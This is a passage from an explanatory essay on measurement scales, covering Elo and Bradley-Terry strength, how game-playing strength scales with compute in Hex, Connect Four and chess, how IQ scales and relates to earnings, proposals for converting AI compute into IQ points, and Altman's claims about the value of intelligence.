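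Elo ratings are logarithms of an older measure, from a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each player a strength. When players with strengths *u* and *w* meet, the first has an expected score of *u* / (*u* + *w*). Fogelson and colleagues credit Ord with a helpful way to picture this: each player holds as many lottery tickets as they have strength, and a single draw decides the game. The two measures are linked by

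Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength).

Multiplying every strength by the same number changes none of the predictions, so strength is a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. A player who is twice as strong as another has twice the odds of winning against any given opponent. Multiplying every strength by the same number adds a constant to every Elo rating, so Elo is only an interval scale.

Researchers can also check whether the scale works by having players compete. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. Epoch AI and METR fit the same kind of curve to test results, but test results measure ability less directly than wins measure skill at a game.

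### Steady, accelerating or finished

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 60 Elo points to a program that starts out evenly matched with a fixed opponent, in a game without draws. Each doubling then multiplies the program's odds of winning by about 1.41, so those odds grow roughly as the square root of compute.

| Doublings of compute | Compute | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
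| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 900 | 178 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

When the horizontal axis counts doublings of compute, Elo rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially and the win rate levels off. A reader could describe the same program as improving steadily, accelerating or no longer improving. If the axis shows raw compute instead, all three curves flatten, though the odds flatten the least.

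Which curve matters depends on how much a win or a loss is worth. After ten doublings of compute, someone paid for each win against this opponent can raise their win rate by at most 3 percentage points. Someone who loses a fortune with each defeat may still find the next ten doublings worth buying, because they cut the loss rate from 3% to 0.1%. If the opponent buys compute too, only the ratio between the two budgets affects the odds, so doubling both changes nothing.

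### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the size of the network. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself, using a search through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair play 1,024 games, half with each colour.

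He then took the best rating reached with each amount of compute. On every board size, ratings stayed close to random play at first, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so the 9 × 9 board needed nearly 120,000 times as much as the 3 × 3 board.

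Jones reports that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He compared this to a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that model, a player with twice as many draws also wins two-thirds of the time. One possible explanation is that a Hex player has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but Jones considered the evidence too weak to treat the agreement as more than a coincidence.

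In the toy model, strength is proportional to compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points. Jones's slope is steeper, at 500 points per tenfold increase, which means strength grows as compute to the power 1.25. The difference is small for a player with twice its opponent's compute, who wins 70% of games instead of 67%, but with ten times the compute the odds of winning are 18 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. While their playing strength is still rising, Hex players therefore show increasing returns to raw compute in winning odds and diminishing returns in Elo points.

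### Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the general conversion from Elo to strength. If a player's Elo rating rises by *c* points whenever some resource grows tenfold, the player's strength grows as that resource to the power *c*/400. A straight line on a plot of Elo against log compute is therefore a power law in strength. Neumann and Gros note that earlier researchers had sometimes missed such power laws because they reported only Elo.

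Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They varied layer width from 4 to 256 neurons, repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 when the network had the best size for the compute budget. With ample compute, it grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

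An exponent of 0.55 corresponds to 220 Elo points for ten times the compute, less than half of Jones's figure. In these games, returns to raw compute diminish even when measured in winning odds. Neumann and Gros could not explain why their results differed from Jones's results for Hex. They suggested the difference might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones had made his networks deeper as well as wider. They also warned that different training settings could change their exponents.

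Prediction error did not substitute well for measuring strength through actual play. The networks' loss on positions labelled by a program that had solved the game was a poor predictor of how their strength would grow with size.

Larger networks aren't always stronger, so the number of parameters doesn't always rank players correctly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that ratings in Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play doesn't explain the peak in Oware, because players trained with other settings got higher ratings. The paper's explanation is that many games end in a small set of similar positions, and the largest networks learned these easy endgame positions at the expense of the openings.

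### Six decades of chess and Go programs

The studies above trained small networks under controlled conditions, whereas Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical data. They compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each could examine per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. For Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points.

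The way chess programs search helps explain the straight line. If each player has 10 possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Looking one move further takes ten times the compute. If each extra move also adds a similar number of rating points, the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern outside games. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. In protein folding, it was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score, though only five systems had usable data. At the oil company BP, the success rate of exploratory offshore wells rose by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding oil. Thompson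 and colleagues concluded that linear gains require exponential growth in computing power. Others have used this result to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which advances in AI research speed up further advances.

The researchers contrasted this logarithmic pattern with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, the contrast comes entirely from the scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is a power law in strength, here with an exponent of about 0.6. The weather result is a better example because degrees of temperature are not logarithmic. But even there, the two patterns fit the records almost equally well. For three-day forecasts, the logarithmic relation explains 94% of the variation and a power law 92%.

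Another calculation in the study is flawed for the same reason. Thompson and colleagues estimated the elasticity of performance with respect to computing power by taking the logarithm of Elo, and got an exponent of 0.05 for both games. Elo has no true zero, so this exponent depends on an arbitrary starting point. Adding 2,000 points to every rating would change no prediction about any game, but it would halve the elasticity for a player rated 2,000. Thompson and colleagues then compared their exponents with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national income, and concluded that an extra unit of ordinary capital brings far more. If performance were measured in winning odds, the exponent for chess would be higher than the one for capital. Neither comparison is very informative, because national income and chess results are different outcomes.

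The historical slopes are also less certain than they look. Software improved over the same decades as computers got faster, so the slopes include some of the gain from better software. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. When they compared changes instead of levels, the gain from tenfold computing power fell to 93 points in chess, with a margin of error that includes zero, and to 209 in Go. They note that this test is demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

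The table converts the main estimates into exponents and odds.

| Players | Elo points for ten times the compute | Exponent of strength | Odds against a player with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, during the climb | 500 | 1.25 | 18 to 1 |
| Toy model of random draws | 400 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 0.62 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 0.61 | 4.0 to 1 |
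| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 3.5 to 1 |

In the rows for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, compute is the total used in training, while for the historical programs it is the computer's speed during play. Allowing for this difference, winning odds rise faster than raw compute above 400 points and more slowly below it.

### When Elo gains shrink

Elo doesn't always rise in a straight line. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that plays at 1,658 Elo when it picks moves without looking ahead and at 3,251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, much less than earlier ones. At the deepest setting, the engine examined more positions at once to make better use of the chip, which may explain some of the drop in gains. A much smaller version of the network gained 176 points from the same step, but its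 margins of error are too wide to establish that it gained more than the larger one.

Jones saw playing strength in Hex flatten similarly when he gave a trained network more search during play. Training and search could partly replace each other. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search. A developer who increases only one of the two can therefore see playing strength flatten, even though increasing both would still improve it.

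### Perfect play and draws

Some games have a highest possible level of play. Jones used a program that plays small Hex boards perfectly and set its rating to zero, so every other player's rating shows how far it is from perfect play. In Connect Four, the straight-line trend stopped holding when players came within about 10 rating points of a perfect opponent. Nobody knows how far today's chess engines are from perfect play.

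Large rating gaps are hard to measure directly. The weakest player that Neumann and Gros could rate against the perfect Connect Four program was almost 1,200 points behind it, which means about one win in a thousand games. Several others never won, so the formula gave them a rating of minus infinity. Neumann and Gros filled the gap with weakened versions of the perfect program. A difference of 2,000 points implies odds of 100,000 to 1, so such a figure almost always comes from a chain of intermediate opponents.

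Draws compress the Elo scale near the top. Suppose a strong engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 55%, which puts it only 35 Elo points ahead. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions to produce fewer draws. This spreads the ratings out, but they then measure how well engines handle positions they might never have reached on their own.

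### The same player with different ratings

Giving each player a single rating also assumes that strength is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would all get the same rating, although the result of every match between them is certain.

Ratings in real games depend partly on the opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests chess networks that choose moves without searching. Larger networks were stronger on every measure, but the networks' ratings on the website Lichess were lower when they played bots instead of people. Possible reasons include a different pool of players, technical problems and bots that exploit the networks' weaknesses in ways people don't.

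Measured playing strength also depends on testing conditions. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which examines chess engines written by AI coding agents, reports that the same engine's measured rating could differ by about 300 points depending on the opponent and time limit. The leading engine Stockfish can be set to play at a chosen rating, but its 2,400 and 2,600 settings turned out to be only about 100 points apart in play. Neumann and Gros had to add some randomness to their players' moves to keep pairs of players from repeating the same game, but too much randomness would have shrunk the gaps between players.

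Thompson and colleagues compare Stockfish's 2021 rating of 3,547 with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, the highest rating any human has reached. Stockfish earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, so the two rating scales may have different zero points. If the zero points are the same, the gap of 665 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his peak.

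### Tasks without an opponent

Most work that people want from AI has no opponent, but researchers can still calculate Elo ratings by comparing agents' scores. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for tasks that an AI agent performs alone. For every pair of agents, it counts the higher score as a win and a tie as half a win. It sets the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero, then fits a straight line to Elo against log compute.

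Such a rating measures how reliably one agent outscores another, which can differ greatly from how much better its work is. Suppose one agent scores one point more than another on average. If both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better agent wins 53% of comparisons and leads by about 20 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, an agent with the same average advantage wins 76% of comparisons and leads by 200 Elo points, ten times as much.

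The invented contest is more useful for judging how well a method uses compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents with independent repeated attempts, where only the best result counts. As in Jones's random draws, making ten times as many attempts gives 10 to 1 odds of winning, a lead of exactly 400 Elo points, however the scores are distributed. A method uses extra compute better than repeated sampling does only if it gains more than 400 points from ten times the compute. Ord lacked this kind of baseline when he tried to tell from OpenAI's chart whether o1 beat brute force.

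## IQ points and human achievement

Chess players earn their ratings by beating one another. People who take an intelligence test have no opponent, and their raw score, the number of correct answers, depends on which questions the designers chose. Test publishers get around this by ranking people. They give the test to a large reference group, work out what share of the group falls below each raw score, and find the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it:

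IQ = 100 + 15 × *z*,

where *z* is that point's distance from the middle of the curve in standard deviations.

Suppose half of the reference group gives fewer than 20 correct answers, 84% fewer than 30 and 97.7% fewer than 50. Raw scores of 20, 30 and 50 become IQs of 100, 115 and 130. The first 15 IQ points represent ten more correct answers and the next 15 represent twenty more. Both steps are 15 points because the publisher chose a bell curve. A different curve would have kept everyone in the same order but changed the gaps between their scores.

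Scores also depend on the reference group. The Finnish army sorts conscripts into stanines, nine bands of ability with 5 in the middle and borders half a standard deviation apart. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports that the army kept the borders fixed for years while conscripts' results improved. It apparently reset them in 1996, and the average stanine fell from 5.87 to 5.17 between two consecutive test years, although average raw scores were still rising. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* reports a similar break in Norway's conscription test, where the norms changed for men born from 1961 onwards while the questions stayed the same.

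### Whether ability is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychometricians, who study mental measurement, assumed that mental ability is a quantity instead of testing whether it is. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as anyone can check by laying rods end to end. Whether mental ability has this kind of structure is a factual question. Michell partly blames Stevens, whose broad definition of measurement as assigning numbers by a rule made the question easy to overlook.

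Abilities can't be laid end to end, but conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory from the 1960s, offers an indirect test. If a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on their ability minus the question's difficulty, the chances must follow certain patterns of order. For example, someone who is more likely than a classmate to solve one question must also be more likely to solve each of the others.

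Defenders of psychometrics reply that item-response models already make such claims, and that data can refute them. The simplest of these models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, is the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index with every slope set to 1. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *d*))),

where *θ* is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Each extra unit of *θ* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question.

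Michell was not satisfied, because the distances in the model come from people's errors. If nobody slipped or guessed, each person would solve every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, and the results would give only an order, not distances. It would be odd if ability became less measurable because people took the test more carefully.

Even when the Rasch model fits test data perfectly, the scale for ability is still a choice. The model gives the probability of a correct answer as *P* = e^*θ* / (e^*θ* + e^*d*), where *θ* is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Substituting *A* for e^*θ* and *D* for e^*d* gives *P* = *A* / (*A* + *D*), which is the Bradley-Terry formula for players' strengths. Someone two units ahead on the *θ* scale is 7.4 times as able on the *A* scale. Both versions make the same predictions for every question, so test results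 can't be used to tell whether ability rises by equal steps or by equal factors.

### A widening gap that can also shrink

Changing the scale can reverse a finding as well as change a curve's shape. American researchers had reported that the gap between black and white children's reading scores was fairly small when they started school but grew over the next few years, which suggested that schools might be widening it. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked whether this growth depended on the spacing of the test scores.

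They begin with an invented class of 20 black and 20 white children who take a test with four levels. In each group, two children are at the bottom level and two are at the top. Of the other 16 black children, 14 are at the second level and 2 at the third. Of the other 16 white children, 2 are at the second level and 14 at the third. If the levels are numbered 0 to 3, the gap between the group averages is 0.73 standard deviations. The gap disappears if the step between the two middle levels is negligible, and it grows to 1.20 standard deviations if only that step matters.

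Bond and Lang then looked for scales that kept the order of real scores but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade. They used the PIAT, a reading test from a long-running family survey, and the reading test from the ECLS-K, a national study, with data on 11,414 children from the latter. The table gives the gap in standard deviations.

| Test and scale | Kindergarten | Third grade | Change |
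|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |
| ECLS-K, published scale | 0.40 | About 0.75 | About +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 | +0.62 |

The extreme PIAT scales are hard to believe because they treat most scores as nearly equal and put large jumps between a few groups of them. But a milder scale also reversed the published trend. Bond and Lang chose it to maximize the correlation between kindergarten scores and a vocabulary test the same children had taken at age three. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, yet on this scale the gap narrowed from 0.24 to 0.19. About 18% of the third-graders had scored higher than any kindergartner, so the scale was an extrapolation for them.

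Some conclusions held across scales. On the ECLS-K, the third-grade gap was between about 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations on all three scales. Comparing groups at one time was therefore safer than comparing the gap across years, because children had moved to a different part of the scale by then.

Relating scores to something people care about can narrow the choice of scale. In a follow-up paper, Bond and Lang rescaled the scores by how much education children with those scores went on to get. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large from the start and roughly constant, and a few measures of family background explained most of it. But this scale measures schooling, and one based on wages or health could produce a different result.

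### From the average person to the top 1%

The same problem affects the question of whether very high ability still helps. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) analysed data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain. They found no threshold beyond which higher scores stopped helping, contrary to the popular belief that there is one at an IQ of about 120. They also found no real downside to high ability. Most outcomes in education, work, health and social life either rose in a roughly straight line with test scores or were almost unrelated to them. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained on average only another 0.1% of the differences between people.

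General samples contain few people with extremely high scores. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth addressed this by giving gifted children of about 13 a college entrance test designed for much older students, which was hard enough to separate their scores. Decades later, those in the top quarter of the top 1% had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. A test on which the whole top 1% scored near the maximum would have hidden this difference.

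Wai (2014) cites an estimate that a third of the whole range of ability lies within this top 1%. How strongly this suggests that differences at the top are large depends on the scale. In a bell curve for eight billion people, the highest and lowest individuals would each be about 6.3 standard deviations from the middle, and the top 1% would take up about 32% of the distance between them. With a million people the share would be about 25%, and on a percentile scale it is 1% by definition.

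### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, seemed to find the opposite. They linked the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the top 2–3%, according to Keuschnigg in Wealth Professional's *There is an income level at which intelligence plateaus*.

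The Swedish test has a low ceiling. It combines logical, spatial, verbal and technical subtests into a single stanine, a score from 1 to 9, according to *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals*. By the standard definition, the top stanine starts at an IQ of about 126, so men with IQs of 130 and 160 would both score 9. About 15% of the men in the Swedish sample scored 8 or 9, according to the blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023).

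But the ceiling is a poor explanation for the plateau. Average scores levelled off around 7, well below the maximum of 9. Terviö notes, citing the Swedish paper's appendix, that the share of men with a 9 also fell steeply among the top few per cent of earners. If ability were rising beyond what the scale could record, that share should have grown. Terviö also compared stanines with a nearly continuous score in Finnish data and found that the choice of score made very little difference to the shape of the curve.

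The more important limit is that the Swedish chart shows average ability at each wage. Measuring returns to ability requires the average wage at each level of ability, and that curve can have a very different shape. The following table describes 10,000 invented men.

| IQ | Men | Earn €30,000 | Earn €60,000 | Earn €120,000 | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,000 | 8,550 | 360 | 90 | €32,100 |
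| 115 | 900 | 765 | 108 | 27 | €36,300 |
| 130 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | €51,000 |
| Average IQ | | 101.4 | 105.6 | 105.6 | |

The bottom row levels off, as in Sweden, with men earning €120,000 no more able on average than men earning €60,000. The last column steepens, with the first 15 IQ points adding €4,200 to the average wage and the next 15 adding €14,700. In this example, ability strongly affects who gets a high wage, but whose high wage then doubles depends on luck.

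Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau partly because of luck. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, traces the idea to simulations by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Extremely able people are rare and already do well, so luck can't help them much. Moderately able people are far more numerous, and the luckiest of them fill many of the top places. The Swedish result supports the claim that a very high wage is weak evidence of very high ability, but not the claim that very high ability earns nothing extra.

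### Finland and Norway

Attempts to find the plateau in neighbouring countries have failed. Terviö compared Finnish military test scores with average earnings at ages 35 to 45, the ages used in the Swedish study. His strictest sample contained 336,000 men. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar below the top tenth of earners, but the Finnish curve got steeper at the top. Men in the top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who were only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th percentile of earnings. The share of men in the highest ability stanine reached 29% among the top 1% of earners.

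*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) added Norwegian data. Its abstract, quoted by Cowen (2024) in *IQ matters more at the very top*, describes over 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1%. The abstract also reports that the slope was steepest at the top both for ability by earnings and for earnings by ability.

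Nobody has explained the difference from Sweden. Terviö suggested that top earners in the two countries might take different shares of their income as capital gains, which wage records don't include, or that future top earners in Sweden had taken the test less seriously, but he found neither explanation convincing. The Finnish records also replace each wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which should flatten the curve, if anything. Two larger samples with the same result are better evidence than one smaller sample, but the conflicting results could each be right for their own countries.

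Even within Finland, the shape depends on the units. When Terviö plotted earnings percentile against ability percentile, the line was almost straight between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly steeper above that. When he plotted earnings in euros, the steepening at the top was more visible, because the gaps between neighbouring earners widen there. Ability percentiles also exaggerate the steepness at the top, because moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile takes about 16 IQ points, compared with about 3 from the 50th to the 59th. Terviö reports that the steepening remains when he uses standardised scores, so percentiles alone can't account for it.

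Rare achievements rise more sharply with IQ than average ones do. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors with patents, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

### Straight in log wages, curved in money

Economists usually estimate the percentage by which one IQ point raises earnings. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, lists American estimates from 0.9% to about 2.4% per point. Much of the association operates through education, so a higher score may raise earnings only for people who can stay in school longer.

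Suppose each point adds 2%, a middling value in the review, and a person with an IQ of 100 earns €30,000.

| IQ | Log wage (natural) | Wage | Gain from the previous 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.31 | €30,000 | |
| 115 | 10.61 | €40,400 | €10,400 |
| 130 | 10.90 | €54,300 | €14,000 |
| 145 | 11.20 | €73,100 | €18,800 |

The log wage rises by 0.30 at each step, so returns to IQ look linear on a chart of log wages and explosive on a chart of the same people's wages in euros.

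This curvature comes from a constant percentage gain per IQ point, so it isn't evidence of a special premium for genius, which would make even log wages bend upwards at the top. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes another reason finances could curve upwards. People with higher ability tend to be more patient and more willing to take risks, and the returns on savings and investments compound over time.

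### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

The 2026 LessWrong post from the first section equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 IQ points by treating the widths of two kinds of S-curve as equivalent. For AI systems to go from 10% to 90% on a typical benchmark, effective compute has to grow between threefold and a hundredfold, and tenfold on average. For people to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of solving a question on an IQ test, their IQ has to rise by 25 to more than 70 points, and 50 on average.

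The comparison is between whole benchmarks and single questions. A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard questions, which spreads out its curve, and the post says that many designers do this on purpose. If the curve for a single question spanned only half as many factors of ten as the curve for a whole benchmark, the rate would be 100 points per tenfold increase instead of 50. The post's range of 25 to 100 allows for errors of about this size.

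The post also uses the ordinary IQ scale as support. Between about 70 and 145, IQs based on ranking people agree closely with those based on item-response models, and the post concludes that IQ is roughly logarithmic in the compute a mind would need. The agreement shows only that people's abilities follow something like a bell curve on the item-response scale. It doesn't show how IQ relates to compute, because no human test records how much compute a person used.

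A more direct measurement gives a lower rate. TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to AI models, found that scores on questions kept off the internet rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The post assumes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so this is also 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase, which is below the post's own range. The post treats the result as a lower bound because some human test questions are very easy for AI models and others are very hard, which makes their overall score rise slowly. This is a fair objection to the measurement, but it is also a reason to doubt that one IQ number can describe an AI model. The post proposes measuring the widths on the same unpublished questions for people and AI models, and says nobody has done this properly.

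### Similar brains, different abilities

At 50 points per tenfold increase, the 90 points between an IQ of 55 and one of 145 correspond to a 63-fold difference in effective compute. Human brains differ by far less. This puzzle is the subject of another LessWrong post. Brain volume varies between people by less than a factor of two, and scaling laws imply that such differences should hardly matter. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, 20% more parameters lower a model's loss by only 1.4%. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple tasks.

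The post considers four explanations:

- People may be at a point where a tiny fall in prediction error makes many more tasks solvable.
- The differences may be small in absolute terms and look large because test designers choose tasks on which people differ, leaving out everything that nearly everyone or nobody can do.
- Something other than size may cause the differences, such as harmful mutations that make signals in the brain noisier.
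- Brains may differ in their wiring in ways that change how well they use extra neurons.

It favours a mixture of the first and third, with some of the second. Chinchilla's loss was only a few per cent lower than Gopher's, but its exam results were much better, which gives the first some support. The second is a problem of scale. The human range might be narrow when measured against all the tasks that any animal or machine could attempt, but that wouldn't make a discovery any less valuable.

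Commenters mostly criticized the comparison itself. One asked for evidence that human intelligence follows these scaling laws at all, and the author pointed to research on neuron counts in different species. Another replied that species averages can show the effect of brain size even when differences between individuals hide it. Researchers can change one setting of an artificial network and keep the rest fixed, but two human brains differ in thousands of small ways. A third suggested that people also choose their own training data, as when a child who loves numbers spends years thinking about them. These differences would let IQ vary widely among brains of the same size, so we can't use the human range to work out how many IQ points extra compute would add.

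### An IQ of 1000

The post that proposes 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute applies this rate far above the human range. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 such increases. According to the post, at most about five could come from better hardware before physics stops further gains in energy efficiency, and perhaps five from better algorithms. The remaining eight would have to come from more energy and resources, so the post describes such a system as very hard to build.

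This conclusion depends heavily on how many IQ points each tenfold increase is assumed to add. At 25 points, the same rise takes 36 tenfold increases, and an IQ of 1000 is nearly impossible. At 100 points, it takes nine, which the post's allowance for hardware and algorithms would cover without any extra energy, so an IQ of 1000 becomes possible. Both rates are within the post's stated uncertainty.

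The number also needs a meaning. As a rank among people, it has none:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Rarity on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 1000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

The item-response scale can extend further because it is based on questions instead of ranks. Researchers would need increasingly hard questions, each of which some existing person or AI system sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Only AI systems could supply those results for questions too hard for the most able people, so nobody can check the scale's spacing in that range until such systems exist.

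The post offers a different interpretation based on contests between ten hypothetical opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1000, each of whom reliably beats the one before. The numbers would then work like Elo ratings, but their spacing would depend on the contest. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute added 500 Elo points in Hex, while Neumann and Gros's exponent implies 220 in Connect Four. If both gains are equivalent to 50 IQ points, an IQ point corresponds to more than twice as many Elo points in Hex as in Connect Four.

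One reader of the post argued that the S-curves are regular because of how people make benchmarks. Designers choose questions that current models can't yet answer, the reader said, and would produce similar curves however fast AI was improving. The author repeated the case for a log axis, which doesn't answer the objection that designers influence the widths of the curves.

Another reader doubted the exchange rate because small models often seem nearly as clever as much larger ones. By the post's method, halving a model's parameters would lower its IQ by about 30 points. The author cited TrackingAI scores of 130 for Claude Opus 5 and 113 for the smaller Sonnet 5, a gap of 17 points, and added that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the small models better than their size suggests.

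A third reader asked what the extra points are worth, and observed that returns within the human range already vary from task to task. The author agreed that nobody knows how many valuable tasks there are at each level of difficulty. The value of the points also depends on how easy it is to try again. On the post's average curve, 34 more IQ points raise the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 50%. Someone with a 5% chance could do as well with 14 independent attempts, provided they could recognise a correct solution. Those 34 points are worth a great deal if each attempt takes a scientist ten years, and very little if a computer can make and check all 14 in a minute.

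## Log intelligence and the money it earns

Whether smarter AI is worth the compute behind it depends on what people will pay for the results. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an optimistic answer in a short essay, *Three Observations*. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly compute and data. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

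### From log intelligence to a power of compute

The first observation alone is no reason to invest. If "intelligence" means the logarithm of resources, the observation is true by definition and does not establish what anyone gains from higher intelligence. The case for spending more therefore depends on the third observation.

Start with a weaker claim, that value is merely exponential in intelligence. Let intelligence *q* be log₁₀ *C*, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit, and suppose that each unit multiplies value by *m*. Then

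*V* = *V*₀ × *m*^*q* = *V*₀ × *C*^(log₁₀ *m*).

Intelligence drops out of the equation, leaving value as a power law in compute with exponent log₁₀ *m*. In every row of the following table, value is exponential in intelligence.

| Value multiplies by, per tenfold compute | Exponent | Value at 1,000 times the compute | Value per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 8 times | 0.008 times |
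| 5 | 0.70 | 125 times | 0.125 times |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 times | Unchanged |
| 20 | 1.30 | 8,000 times | 8 times |

"Exponential value" is compatible with diminishing, constant or increasing returns to spending on compute, depending on whether the exponent is below one, equal to one or above one.

With an exponent below one, a developer should still keep buying compute until the next unit would bring in less than it costs. If the exponent is 0.5, halving the price of compute makes it worth buying four times as much, which doubles the total bill. Investment can therefore grow exponentially despite diminishing returns, as long as compute keeps getting cheaper. With an exponent above one, a project that is profitable at one size is even more profitable at a larger size, until something other than money limits it.

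Value that is truly super-exponential in intelligence eventually outgrows every power of compute, but this may take a very large increase in compute. Suppose that value is 10 to the power 0.1 × *q*², where *q* is the number of tenfold increases in compute. At any given point, value then grows as compute to the power 0.2 × *q*. This exponent starts at zero and reaches one only when compute has grown 100,000-fold. By then, value per unit of compute has fallen about 300-fold, and it returns to its starting level only when compute has grown ten-billion-fold. People might also use "super-exponential" loosely, for example when the exponent rises from 0.3 towards 0.8, in which case value per unit of compute never stops falling.

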